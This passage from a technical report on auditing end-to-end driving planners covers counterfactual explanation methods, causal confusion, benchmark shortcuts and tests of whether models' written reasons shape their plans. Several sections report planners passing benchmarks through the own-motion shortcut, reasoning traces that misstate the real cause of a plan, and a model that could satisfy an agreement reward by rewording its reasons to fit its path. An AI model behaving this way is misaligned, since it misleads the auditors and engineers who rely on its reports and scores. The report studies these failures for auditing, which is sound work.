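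Closed-loop simulation avoids these errors but makes individual effects harder to separate. Removing a pedestrian changes the car's speed, which changes when the following driver brakes, which may change the car's next plan. An auditor can use open-loop tests to find what altered the first decision and closed-loop simulation to find whether that decision leads to danger.

Some newer simulators are world models, networks that predict future camera images from past ones and a chosen action. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) lists several whose developers claim they can predict counterfactuals. The developers of two of them, Vista and Drive-WM, offer videos of unusual or alternative manoeuvres as evidence, and Waymo has simulated a recorded drive along a different route. An auditor needs more than realistic video, because to answer a counterfactual question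 about a past event, in Pearl's sense, the simulation must preserve everything the changed action would not have affected. If the video also alters the speed of an oncoming van, the auditor cannot tell which difference the planner responded to.

### Searching for the smallest change that alters a decision

Finding a counterfactual explanation is an optimisation problem. For a model M and an original scene x₀, the search looks for a new scene x that minimises

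L_decision(M(x), y) + λ × L_dist(x₀, x).

Here y is the decision that the auditor wants to reach, such as "move forward" instead of "stop". L_decision is small when the model favours y, L_dist is small when the new scene resembles the original, and λ sets the price of a larger change. A common choice for L_decision is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to y. With λ = 0.3, three invented candidates for a car waiting at a red light compare as follows:

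| Change to the scene | p | −ln(p) | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light slightly dimmer | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.1 | 1.64 |
| Light turned green | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Light turned green, road emptied, weather changed | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.0 | 1.21 |

The green light wins because it changes the decision at a low cost.

If the search can alter any pixel, it tends to find adversarial examples, which are changes that flip the decision but are too faint for a person to see. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. An invisible change shows that a model is fragile, but it does not identify anything on the road that the auditor could test.

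Researchers therefore restrict the search to realistic scenes with a generative model G, which turns a short list of numbers z into an image. The search now minimises

L_decision(M(G(z)), y) + λ × L_dist(z₀, z),

where z₀ is the list that reproduces the original scene. At each step, the computer calculates how the decision would respond to a small change in z and adjusts z accordingly. This requires gradients from the model under audit.

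### STEEX and OCTET

A research laboratory at Valeo, a French car parts supplier, developed two early methods for driving scenes. One, *STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022), uses one network to label every pixel with one of 20 classes, such as road, car or traffic light, and another to summarise the appearance of each class in a separate list of numbers. The search adjusts these numbers in 100 steps while the layout stays fixed, so it can turn a light green or switch off brake lights but cannot move a car.

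Jacob and colleagues applied STEEX to a network that predicted from one image whether the car could move forward. In one scene with a red light and a stopped car ahead, STEEX turned the light green and switched off the other car's brake lights. To test whether both changes were necessary, the researchers let STEEX alter only the traffic light. Changing the light alone flipped the decision to "move forward", although the stopped car still blocked the way. In other scenes, green or red gleams on the fronts of buildings changed the decision.

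*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2022) removed the restriction on layout. Its generator builds a scene from 40 "blobs", each with a position, size, shape, angle and style, so the search can also move, add or remove objects. The distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all the blobs, which favours altering a few objects over altering many slightly. In one scene, the model did not choose "stop" although the car in front seemed to have its brake lights on. OCTET showed that the model would have chosen "stop" if that car had been closer with clearer brake lights, or if another vehicle had also had its brake lights on. The researchers had not expected the other vehicle to matter and suggested investigating the model further.

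The OCTET paper also tested whether people could learn about a model from its counterfactual images. The researchers trained a network to judge whether the car could turn right, with a planted defect that let cars on the left affect the decision. Two groups of 20 people saw images with the network's decisions, and one group also saw the counterfactuals. That group later correctly predicted 70% of the network's decisions on new images, compared with 52.5% for the control group. When asked to describe the model, 65% of the group that had seen counterfactuals mentioned the left side, and nobody in the control group did.

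The effect is large for such small groups, but seven of the 20 people who saw the counterfactuals still missed the defect. The study also compared counterfactuals only with no explanation. Other studies have been less encouraging. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) used artificial pictures of animals and found that two explanation methods did not do significantly better than a simple display based on the model's outputs, although counterfactuals helped people find the strongest bias. In *ACTER* (2024), non-experts looked at crashes by a simulated highway driver. Counterfactuals that changed the driver's earlier actions did not help them diagnose or correct the failures.

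### From single images to whole models and planners

STEEX lets the user choose which part of the scene the search may alter. *SAFE* (2023) argued that this choice might exclude the best explanation, and confined the changes to pixels that a heatmap marked as important. The user no longer has to guess, but the result depends on the heatmap. If the heatmap misses the crossing markings, the search cannot reveal that the model relies on them.

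Each counterfactual also explains only one image, while an auditor needs to know about a whole class of situations. Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, revised in 2026, addressed this by combining many counterfactuals. In *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025), the procedure has four steps:

1. Generate counterfactuals for many images.
2. Have a vision-language model describe in words what changed in each one.
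3. Have a language model propose general explanations from these descriptions.
4. Edit new images to add or remove each proposed cause, and measure how much the decision changes.

For the network with the planted defect, the language model proposed 13 possible reasons for "cannot turn right", including dense traffic in the left lane, a wet road and a bright dashboard. Edits for the strongest candidates produced effects of 51%, 45% and 27%, on a scale where 0% means no effect and 100% a perfect one. This last step is a controlled change, so an auditor could rely on the result even though a language model can easily propose a cause that merely sounds sensible. Zablocki reports that GIFT's explanations raised detection of the planted defect from 65% to 100%, but gives no group size for the 100% figure.

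All these methods explained networks that judged single images. In *DRIV-EX*, Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) applied counterfactual search to LC-LLM, a language model that reads a written description of highway traffic and produces a lane decision and a path. They chose dangerous scenes that the model had handled safely and searched for the smallest change to the description that would make it choose the unsafe manoeuvre. The search uses gradients to find which words to change, and a language model then rewrites the description to keep it fluent and close to the original. In one case, slowing another vehicle from 98.21 to 93.21 km/h and adjusting the car's own speed was enough to cause a collision.

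The researchers counted a search as successful only if the edited description flipped the planner's decision, kept the original format and stayed close to the original meaning. With a planner built on the language model Llama 3, DRIV-EX succeeded in 61% of scenes, compared with 49% for the best competing method. The rates were 69% and 43% with Mistral, and 34% and 30% with Qwen 2.5. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no dangerous change exists.

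Cardiel and colleagues trained two planners to rely on shortcuts to check that the method could find them. One planner based its lane decision on whether its own vehicle was a car or a truck, and the other used the last digit of other vehicles' speeds. Both performed about as well as normal planners on data that contained the same pattern, so ordinary validation would have missed the defects.

| Planted shortcut | Search changed the planted cue | Search changed other parts of the description | Change matched the planted rule |
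|---|---|---|---|
| Type of own vehicle | 89.5% | 8.0% | 84.2% |
| Last digit of other vehicles' speeds | 52.9% | 5.3% | 34.0% |

The vehicle-type result rests on only 19 cases, but the contrast with the rest of the description is large.

They then examined the planner without a planted defect. In more than half of the cases where the search turned "keep lane" into a right lane change that caused a collision, it altered the car's sideways speed. Cardiel and colleagues call this reliance on sideways speed a shortcut that the model puts ahead of safety. But a car already moving sideways to the right is usually changing lanes, so the model may have learned to predict what the driver will do, which is a reasonable use of sideways speed, without learning when the manoeuvre is unsafe.

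Retraining the planner without sideways speed and acceleration reduced its collisions from 753 to 736, a fall of about 2% that could be due to chance. Removing all information on speed and acceleration reduced collisions to 631 but nearly doubled the error in predicted distance along the road. If sideways speed had been the main cause of the collisions, removing it should have had a larger effect.

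DRIV-EX works only with written descriptions and cannot add or remove a vehicle. Its developers name image-based planners as a next step. Most end-to-end planners work from images, so an auditor who wants counterfactuals for them would have to combine a realistic image generator with a search over whole paths.

### Causal confusion

Most learned planners learn at least part of their behaviour by imitating recorded human drivers. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how this can go wrong, using two imagined networks that learn to drive from video. The first network's video shows the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second network's video is the same, but with the dashboard covered. Both networks imitate the recordings well, but only the second drives properly on the road. The first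 has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light comes on only after someone brakes.

The network with more information drives worse because the cause and its effect always occur together in the recordings. Ordinary validation does not reveal the problem, because the light and the need to brake occur separately only when the network itself is driving.

De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two identical networks learned to drive from overhead images, and one of them also received the car's past positions:

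| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The network with past positions imitated the recordings better but drove worse. A car's recent motion helps predict what its driver will do next, because drivers mostly continue what they are doing, but it is a poor guide to when they should stop. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) deals with a related fault, the inertia problem, in which a stopped car may fail to start again because stationary cars in the training data mostly stayed stationary from one moment to the next.

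To address causal confusion, De Haan and colleagues treat each input as a possible cause. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, so 10 inputs give 1,024 sets and 20 give more than a million. They train one network that can drive with any of these sets, then find the right set by asking an expert what to do in selected situations or by letting the network drive and scoring the result. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* criticises the method because the number of sets grows exponentially. Research on causal confusion continued with *GABRIL* (2025), which proposed using data on where people look to steer a network towards the right parts of the image.

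### The own-motion shortcut

Between 2023 and 2024, researchers found the same weakness in a test that many developers of end-to-end planners were using. A planner could score well without sensing its surroundings. The open-loop test used nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, and measured how far the planned positions were from the human driver's over the next three seconds. In 2023, Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu built a small network that received no camera or lidar data. Its only inputs were the car's past path, its speed and acceleration, and whether it was to go left, right or straight on. Its distance errors were as low as those of planners that processed the whole scene.

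Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that about three-quarters of the nuScenes dataset consists of driving straight ahead, and that planners that received the car's own speed relied on it heavily. A car travelling at a constant 10 metres per second covers 30 metres in three seconds. If the driver instead slows gently, at 0.2 metres per second squared, the constant-speed prediction is wrong by only 0.9 metres.

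An average also hides rare failures. Suppose that in 10 of 1,000 scenes the driver brakes from 10 metres per second to a stop in two seconds. A planner that ignores the reason for braking and keeps its speed will be 20 metres off after three seconds in each of those scenes. This adds only 0.2 metres to its average error over all 1,000 scenes, even though the planner fails to brake in every emergency.

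New benchmarks made the shortcut less useful. NAVSIM, introduced in 2024, leaves out scenes in which continuing at the same speed would score well. It also simulates four seconds of driving along the planned path and scores collisions, progress and whether the car stays on the road. A network given only the car's own motion scored about 66 out of 100, compared with about 84 for an established planner that used a camera and lidar. Other road users did not react to the car in the first version, but a 2025 version added reacting traffic and tests that start slightly off the recorded path, with synthetic camera images. Bench2Drive, also from 2024, is fully closed-loop and uses 220 short routes in a simulator, each built around a situation such as a car cutting in.

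An auditor can test for the shortcut directly by changing the scene while keeping the car's speed and past path the same, for example by adding a stopped lorry 30 metres ahead. If the plan stays the same, the planner is ignoring the lorry. Changing the speed in the same scene is less informative, because a good planner should also respond to speed, since a faster car has to brake earlier.

### A controlled change at a crossing

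An auditor who suspects that a planner relies on crossing markings can vary the markings and the presence of a pedestrian independently. In a hypothetical experiment on a new system, a simulated car approaches a place in the road with or without painted markings, and a pedestrian either steps into the road or is absent. The auditor runs each of the four versions 150 times, randomizing the lighting, the car's speed and the pedestrian's clothing for every run.

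| | Markings | No markings |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 149 of 150 braked (99.3%) | 96 of 150 braked (64.0%) |
| No pedestrian | 12 of 150 braked (8.0%) | 1 of 150 braked (0.7%) |

With a pedestrian present, the markings add 99.3 − 64.0 = 35.3 percentage points. The 95% interval for a difference between two proportions p₁ and p₂, each from n runs, is approximately

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

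Here the square root is 0.040, so the interval runs from about 28 to 43 points. Chance does not plausibly explain this result, so the system depends on paint.

Without markings, the presence of a pedestrian raises the car's braking rate by 63 percentage points, but the car still fails to brake for 54 of the 150 pedestrians. The markings add only seven points when no pedestrian is present, so they matter mainly when someone is there. The network may be using them to confirm that the person is about to cross. The implications for approval depend partly on whether the ODD includes streets where people cross without markings.

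An attribution could make this system look safe. If the auditor divides the credit for braking by SHAP's rule, starting from the empty road, the pedestrian's score in the scene with both cues is

½ × [(64.0 − 0.7) + (99.3 − 8.0)] = 77.3 points,

and the markings' score is 21.3. The pedestrian gets 78% of the credit, as a reader would hope, while the car misses more than a third of pedestrians on unmarked roads.

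The auditor also needs to rule out the editing itself as the cause of the reduced braking. Removing the paint may leave an unnaturally smooth patch of road, so more runs should replace the markings with an equal area of other paint, such as the outline of a parking bay. If the car still brakes as rarely as it does on bare road, the missing crossing is the likely reason.

The interval assumes 150 independent runs. If they were instead ten replays of each of 15 street scenes, and half of the variance in braking was between scenes, the standard error would be √(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 2.3 times as large, and the interval would extend from about 17 to 54 points. Adding street scenes would narrow it far more than adding replays.

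### Editing intermediate outputs

The experiment shows that the markings matter, but not which part of the system they affect. Intermediate outputs can help identify that part. Suppose the logs show that the system detected the pedestrian in 147 of the 150 runs without markings. At least 51 of the 54 failures in those runs then happened after detection. Auditors can then check the path the system predicted for her. If the system expected her to stay on the kerb in most of the failed runs, prediction is the likely source of the fault.

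However, a predicted path may not affect the plan. Developers sometimes train a network to output predictions alongside the plan because this helps it learn or gives engineers something to look at. To test whether the planner uses a prediction, the auditor can change it from "stays on the kerb" to "crosses" and run the rest of the system again. If the car now brakes in 47 of the 51 failed runs, the planner uses predictions and the fault lies mainly in how the system makes them. If the car still does not brake, the planner is either not using the prediction or getting different information by another route. As a control, the auditor should also edit the predicted path of someone far from the road, which should not change the plan.

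The same test applies to cost maps. A cost map gives each position around the car, at each future moment t, a number C that is high where driving would be dangerous or illegal. The planner adds up the costs along every candidate path τ and chooses the lowest total:

J(τ) = Σₜ C(τₜ, t).

Suppose that driving on has costs of 2, 2 and 9 over three moments, a total of 13, while slowing down has costs of 2, 3 and 3, a total of 8. The car should slow down. If the auditor reduces the 9 to 2, the total for driving on falls to 6 and the plan should change. If it does, the cost map determines the plan. The auditor still has to find out why the network assigned a cost of 9 to that position.

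Some models pass their information through named concepts, such as "pedestrian about to cross", each with a score. An auditor can set a score to 0 or 1 and observe how the plan changes. The concept's name may be misleading, though, because the network may have learned during training to raise the "pedestrian" score slightly when paint is present, so that the score carries information about both pedestrians and paint. Repeating the crossing experiment with the concept score as the outcome would show whether this has happened.

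These edits are hardest to interpret when information can bypass the edited output. In Waymo's design, a pedestrian deleted from the list of objects could still influence the plan through the embeddings, so an unchanged plan would not prove that the planner ignores the list. The auditor would have to remove the pedestrian from both the list and the embeddings, or from the sensor data.

*Is Energy Guidance All You Need?* (2026) examines a world model whose two outputs, a planned path and a video of the road ahead, look connected but are not. The researchers steered the plan towards hard braking, and in essentially all 35 clips the new path followed the braking target. In a clip that they examined frame by frame, however, the motion in the video stayed the same, as if the car had kept its speed. Anyone who used the video to see what the plan would lead to would have been misled. The experiment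 changed only the plan, so it does not show whether changing the predicted video would alter the plan.

### Rule checkers

A rule checker is software that tests a planned or driven path against explicit rules, such as stopping at red lights or keeping enough distance to brake. One simple rule is that a car approaching an occupied crossing must be able to stop before it. The checker computes the margin

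m = d − (v × t + v²/(2b)),

where d is the distance to the crossing, v the speed, t the reaction time and b the braking rate. For a car 20 metres away at 12 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the margin is 20 − (6 + 14.4) = −0.4 metres. The car has broken the rule.

The checker gives the same margin of −0.4 metres whether the system failed to detect the pedestrian, expected her to wait or gave too little weight to avoiding her. Given the true positions from the Tempe crash, a checker would have flagged the car's failure to slow down but not the discarded tracking history that led to it. But a checker needs no access to the model and can process thousands of simulated drives overnight, so the auditor can then apply explanation methods to the drives with the smallest margins.

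The auditor can also use the margin m in place of L_decision in a counterfactual search, which then looks for the smallest change to the scene that makes m negative. This suits planners better than a target decision such as "stop", because many different paths can be safe and the rule covers them all.

Rules need exceptions, which are difficult to write. A car may have to cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, and a checker without that exception will report a fault even though a competent driver would have done the same. Some systems also have their own checker that rejects or corrects bad plans. The auditor should then log the plans from before this check too, because the final plans can look safe even when the planner keeps producing dangerous ones.

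### Realism, unfamiliar scenes and the number of factors

An altered scene is useful only if the system responds to it as it would to a real one. Realistic street scenes have been harder to generate than portraits. STEEX scored 58.8 for driving scenes and between 10 and 27 for faces on a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better. STEEX also reports that regions outside the target may change slightly because the generator does not reproduce the original exactly. The auditor should therefore first run the system on the reconstructed scene without any intended change. If the plan already differs from the plan for the real image, the auditor has to either use the reconstruction as the baseline for comparison or discard the scene.

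The most direct way to check a simulator is to stage some of its scenes on a test track. If the invented car brakes for 64% of pedestrians on unmarked simulated roads and 90% on an unmarked track, either the simulator exaggerates the fault or the track lacks some of the conditions that cause it. In both cases, the auditor should not report the 35 points as the effect on real roads.

Altered scenes can also be unlike anything in the training data. A failure in such a scene is relevant if the scene can occur in the system's operational design domain. Developers can reasonably object if an edit leaves a pedestrian without a shadow at noon, but a person crossing an unmarked road at dusk is a fair test even if the training data contained no similar scene. Generators also learn from recorded traffic, so they may be unable to produce such scenes at all.

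The number of factors limits every method that works by changing the scene. Ten factors with two values each have 1,024 combinations. At 150 runs per combination and 30 seconds per run, testing them all would take one simulator about 53 days. Setting every factor at random in each run takes far fewer runs. In 600 runs, any given factor is present in about 300 and absent in the rest, which is enough to measure its average effect. However, an average can hide how factors interact, as at the crossing, where the markings added 35 points with a pedestrian and seven without.

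An auditor who only wants to find failures can cover every pair of values of ten such factors with six well-chosen combinations. Running each combination 150 times takes 7.5 hours. These runs would expose a car that fails whenever it is dark and there are no markings, but they could miss one that fails only when it is also raining. The auditor therefore has to choose which sets of three or more factors to test separately, and can find some of them through a counterfactual search or in the training data.

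## Auditing systems that give reasons in words

Some vision-language-action models write a reason for every plan, for example that the car is slowing because the vehicle ahead is braking. If these reasons were always faithful, an auditor could find a shortcut by reading them. The auditor therefore needs to know whether the words help produce the plan or whether the network forms the plan without using them.

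### How driving models learn to give reasons

In 2018 the BDD-X dataset paired driving videos with short explanations written by people. In 2023 the British company Wayve introduced LINGO-1, which commented on driving but did not control the car. Wayve's LINGO-2, introduced in 2024, both commented on driving and controlled the car.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are openly available, so outsiders can test them. NVIDIA released the latest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, on 4 August 2026, according to its *LLM Info*. The model combines a 32-billion-parameter language model with a smaller "action expert" that produces the path. NVIDIA calls its reasoning traces "chains of causation", and Priyadershi and colleagues divide them into three fields: action, target and reason. In the example above, the action is slowing down, the target is the vehicle ahead and the reason is that it is braking.

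NVIDIA suggests using Alpamayo 2 Super as a teacher for smaller models that run in the vehicle. An auditor has to test the smaller model itself, because its plans may depend on its stated reasons more or less strongly than the teacher's plans do.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how NVIDIA taught an earlier version to give reasons. The company collected 700,000 video segments that contained a driving decision. Human annotators first looked at the two seconds before the decision and listed what might matter, such as a pedestrian or a red light. They then watched the next six seconds, chose the driver's decision from a fixed list, and wrote a sentence linking it to items they had already listed. This order kept them from citing events the driver could not yet have seen. Models such as GPT-5 wrote labels in a similar way and were given the path the car then took.

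Each label is therefore written by a person or model explaining someone else's action, already knowing what the driver had done. The labelling rules also affect which cause the label gives. Under these rules, if a car is waiting behind another at a red light, annotators should choose the stopped car over the light because it is the more immediate cause. A model trained on such labels may give the stopped car as its reason even if its plan depends on the light.

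Alpamayo 2 Super can also label new clips, and by default it receives the path that the car later took. If no path was recorded, NVIDIA's instructions let the model predict one and then explain it. An auditor who receives traces from a manufacturer should ask whether the model wrote them before planning or in this labelling mode, when it already had a path to explain.

The next step is supervised training, which makes the recorded words and path more likely by minimising

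L = −E[log π(words | scene) + log π(path | words, scene)].

Here π is the probability that the model assigns, and E is the average over the training data. The second term allows the model to use the words when it predicts the path but does not require it to, so a model that predicts the path equally well from the scene alone gets the same score.

NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers for each scene and training favours those with above-average rewards. One reward came from another AI model, which graded the reasons from 0 to 5 against a reference explanation. A second was 1 if the manoeuvre in the words matched the path and 0 if it did not. A third covered the quality and safety of the path. The results below are for a small version with 0.5 billion parameters:

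| Training | Grade for reasons | Agreement between words and path | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Rewards for reasons, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for its reasons, the reasons were graded higher but matched the car's path less often. A reward for agreement between the reasons and the path corrected this, but it checks only the manoeuvre. A model that slows the car for crossing markings but writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian would still receive the full reward. The model can also earn this reward by changing its words to fit the path, which makes the reasons a better description of the path without giving them any influence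 on the plan.

### How a plan can bypass the words

Alpamayo writes its trace before it plans, but the plan may not follow from the trace. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert has access to everything the language model has stored about the scene, including the images, the prompt and the car's past motion as well as the trace. The plan can therefore draw on the trace, the other inputs or both.

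In other designs, the words cannot affect the plan. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) excluded the model OmniDrive from their tests because its planning component does not receive the reasoning. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that written reasoning may explain an action after the fact, and calls for tests that intervene on the reasoning. An auditor should ask for the architecture first, since it may show whether the words can affect the plan before any test is run.

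### Changing the scene

The simplest test is to alter the scene and see whether the words and the plan change together. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) did this with Alpamayo-R1 and 1,996 recorded clips. They ran each clip once unaltered and once with each of eight alterations, which gave 15,968 comparisons. They fixed the random seed so that chance variation between runs would not affect the results. They counted a reasoning trace as changed if even one word differed.

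The path moved by an average of 4.1 metres when the trace stayed the same and 21.8 metres when it changed. Each distance combines the shifts at all 64 waypoints by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. A value of 21.8 metres therefore corresponds to a typical shift of 21.8/√64 ≈ 2.7 metres per waypoint, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre.

The researchers also reported a correlation of 0.99 between changes in the trace and changes in the path. This figure uses only eight data points, one for each alteration:

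| Alteration | Traces that changed | Paths that moved by over 5 m on the combined measure | Rise in average error against the human driver's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 16.9% | 18.1% | 0.06 m |
| Noise, level 10 | 18.1% | 18.8% | 0.01 m |
| Brighter image | 31.9% | 34.7% | 0.06 m |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 47.3% | 0.09 m |
| Noise, level 30 | 35.0% | 48.5% | 0.07 m |
| Darker image | 39.0% | 51.7% | 0.05 m |
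| Noise, level 50 | 45.4% | 61.0% | 0.15 m |
| Noise, level 70 | 52.7% | 70.6% | 0.30 m |

Alterations that changed more traces also moved more paths, but averages over 1,996 clips don't show how often the two differed in individual clips. The correlation across individual comparisons was 0.53, so changes in the trace account for only about 28% of the variation in path movement (0.53² ≈ 0.28).

The pilot study by Priyadershi and colleagues later cited the 0.99 as a correlation with "trajectory safety". But the correlation is with how far the path moved, and a path can move without becoming more dangerous. Replacing path movement with the last column of the table lowers the correlation across the eight alterations to about 0.80, though that column also doesn't measure safety, only distance from a human driver's path. Darkening the image changed 39% of the traces but had no statistically clear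 effect on the error.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also tested trace changes as an alarm for path movements above 5 metres on the combined measure. The alarm was right 83% of the time but caught only 65% of these movements. It worked best under mild noise, where it caught 79% and gave false alarms in 4% of the other cases. Under the strongest noise, it caught 63% and gave false alarms in 27%. The model kept writing phrases such as "the lane ahead is clear" with the same confidence when the images were badly degraded.

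The pilot examined the 19,461 altered runs with the largest path deviations, a quarter of the total. At least one field of the trace changed in only 48.4% of them. In the other 10,000 or so, the car planned a very different path, but the trace gave the same action, target and reason. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the pilot counted changes in the fields and used a different set of alterations. But both studies show that an unchanged trace is poor evidence of an unchanged plan. Both come from NVIDIA, so the results are unlikely to reflect a wish to make traces look worse than they are.

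Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that even a strong correlation would not show that the words influence the plan, since noise in the images could affect both separately.

DriveBench, a 2025 benchmark by Xie and colleagues, examined whether answers about driving scenes depend on the images at all. It gave 12 vision-language models clear images, degraded images or no images. Even without an image, the models often produced plausible answers from general knowledge or hints in the question. The models are now outdated, and most were not built to drive.

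The traces did better in more recent tests. Manalu and colleagues took the object that a model had named as relevant and removed it from the camera images, along with its shadow and reflections. They tested Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5 and another driving model, AutoVLA, with more than 100 objects for each model. The new traces consistently stopped mentioning the removed object, so the traces did respond to what was visible. However, the new path did not always match the manoeuvre stated in the new trace. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated manoeuvre from a nudge to the right to a nudge to the left, but its path stayed almost the same.

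### Changing the words

An auditor can test whether a model's reasoning trace influences its planned path by keeping the scene fixed and editing the trace before the model produces the path. Manalu and colleagues did this with four models. They deleted the trace, replaced it with meaningless text of the same length, or changed the decision in it, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to driving on.

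Any edit might disturb the model, even one that preserves the meaning. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each trace and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect of edit = path change after edit − path change after paraphrase.

They compared the result with how far the path moved when they blanked the model's cameras. The percentages below follow from their published averages:

| Model | Delete the trace | Insert meaningless text | Insert a decision from another scene | Rewrite the decision | Negate the decision |
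|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

ORION's results come from a different set of scenes. AutoVLA and ORION reacted more when they lacked a proper trace than when the trace contained a false decision. By contrast, deleting Alpamayo-1.5's trace moved its path no more than paraphrasing it did, but all three kinds of false decision had a clear effect. Perhaps the model can reach the same decision from the images alone, but is still partly influenced by words that contradict them. An auditor who only deleted the trace would have concluded that it had no effect on the path.

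The link between words and plan can matter on the road even though Manalu and colleagues describe it as weak. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so 19% of its effect can still be important. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved the end of its path an average of 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing it did, which could put a car in the wrong lane.

A small effect can also be a good sign, because a safe planner should ignore an edited trace that claims the road is clear while the cameras show a pedestrian. To distinguish such a planner from one that never uses its words, the auditor can choose scenes with two acceptable plans, such as waiting behind a cyclist or passing. If changing "wait" to "pass" in the trace makes the car pass when the road is clear, the words help to determine the plan. The auditor should then make the same edit with an oncoming car in the scene, where the car should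 still wait.

Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 share an architecture, but the released R1 had only supervised training, while 1.5 also had reinforcement learning. The words influence the driving more in 1.5, which suggests that reinforcement learning can strengthen this influence, although one pair of models is little evidence.

Manalu and colleagues separately checked whether unedited paths ended on the side that the trace had announced. AutoVLA's paths did in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another, although false decisions had little effect on the model's path. Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about the rate expected from guessing.

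This comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo. Its training labels include brief nudges around an obstacle, after which the car may return to the middle of its lane. On a bend, the road largely determines where the path ends. An auditor should measure the greatest sideways movement from the lane centre in the announced direction, rather than where the path ends.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained their own models with and without reasons. They used about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, a dataset of real drives, with explanations by GPT-4.1. The models scored as follows when they drove for three seconds in a simulator where other traffic did not react:

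| What the model had | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Images, own motion and route, reasons | 92.38 |
| Images, own motion and route | 92.60 |
| Own motion and route only | 92.54 |
| Images and reasons only | 79.19 |

Training the model to give reasons did not improve its score. Replacing its stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene only lowered the score from 92.38 to 92.17. When the researchers reversed the sideways part of the car's past motion, in every case they inspected the model still gave correct reasons for one direction but planned a path in the other.

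These models relied on the own-motion shortcut described in the previous section. A test that a model can pass without images is unlikely to show whether reasons about what the images show are useful, so Song and colleagues' scores do not rule out that reasons help in situations where a driver has to look.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* found a benefit in more difficult scenes. After fine-tuning on paths alone, the best of six predicted paths was 0.994 metres from the human driver's. Adding reasons to the fine-tuning reduced this distance to 0.868 metres. It also reduced how often the car left the road, from 17% to 11% of 75 difficult simulated scenarios. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the reported uncertainty. The results suggest that learning to give reasons can improve driving, but a network could learn useful features from the explanations in training and then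 plan without using the words.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested Alpamayo-R1 with and without its reasoning trace. The trace reduced the model's average path error from 2.33 to 2.06 metres, and error fell in every condition they tested. However, they suppressed the trace by limiting the model to a single unit of text, which may have disrupted its usual operation. In Manalu and colleagues' experiment, replacing the trace with meaningless text changed Alpamayo-R1's path far less than deleting it did. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having text in the expected place, regardless of its content.

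There appears to be no published test of whether Alpamayo 2 Super's plans depend on its reasoning traces. NVIDIA trained it with reinforcement learning, but an auditor cannot assume it behaves like Alpamayo-1.5.

### Comparing the named cause with the real cause

A driving system's stated reasoning can influence its plan and still give the wrong reason for it. Before relying on a stated cause, an auditor has to test it with a controlled change, such as removing the pedestrian named as the reason for braking and checking whether the system still brakes. The auditor should also remove plausible causes that the reasoning did not mention.

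In an invented example, a car brakes in 200 scenes with a pedestrian at a painted crossing. The cause given in its reasoning trace is the pedestrian in 180 scenes and the markings in the other 20. In 117 of the 180 scenes, the car no longer brakes when the pedestrian is removed, which confirms the stated cause 65% of the time. Removing only the markings prevents the braking in 60 of the 200 scenes, but the markings were the stated cause in just six of those 60, so the trace omitted their influence in 90% of them.

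The auditor needs both figures, because a trace that lists only real causes can still omit the dangerous ones. If the car still brakes when either cue is removed alone, the auditor should remove both together, since each may be enough to make the car brake.

Published work has only begun to make this comparison. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) asks Alpamayo-1.5 which visible objects influence its driving and which do not, and also tests the model's paths under interventions and counterfactuals. These questions are closer to what an auditor needs than a general description of the scene. But the model's answer to a separate question may differ from the trace it writes while planning. Priyadershi and colleagues regard the accuracy of the cause named in a trace as an open problem.

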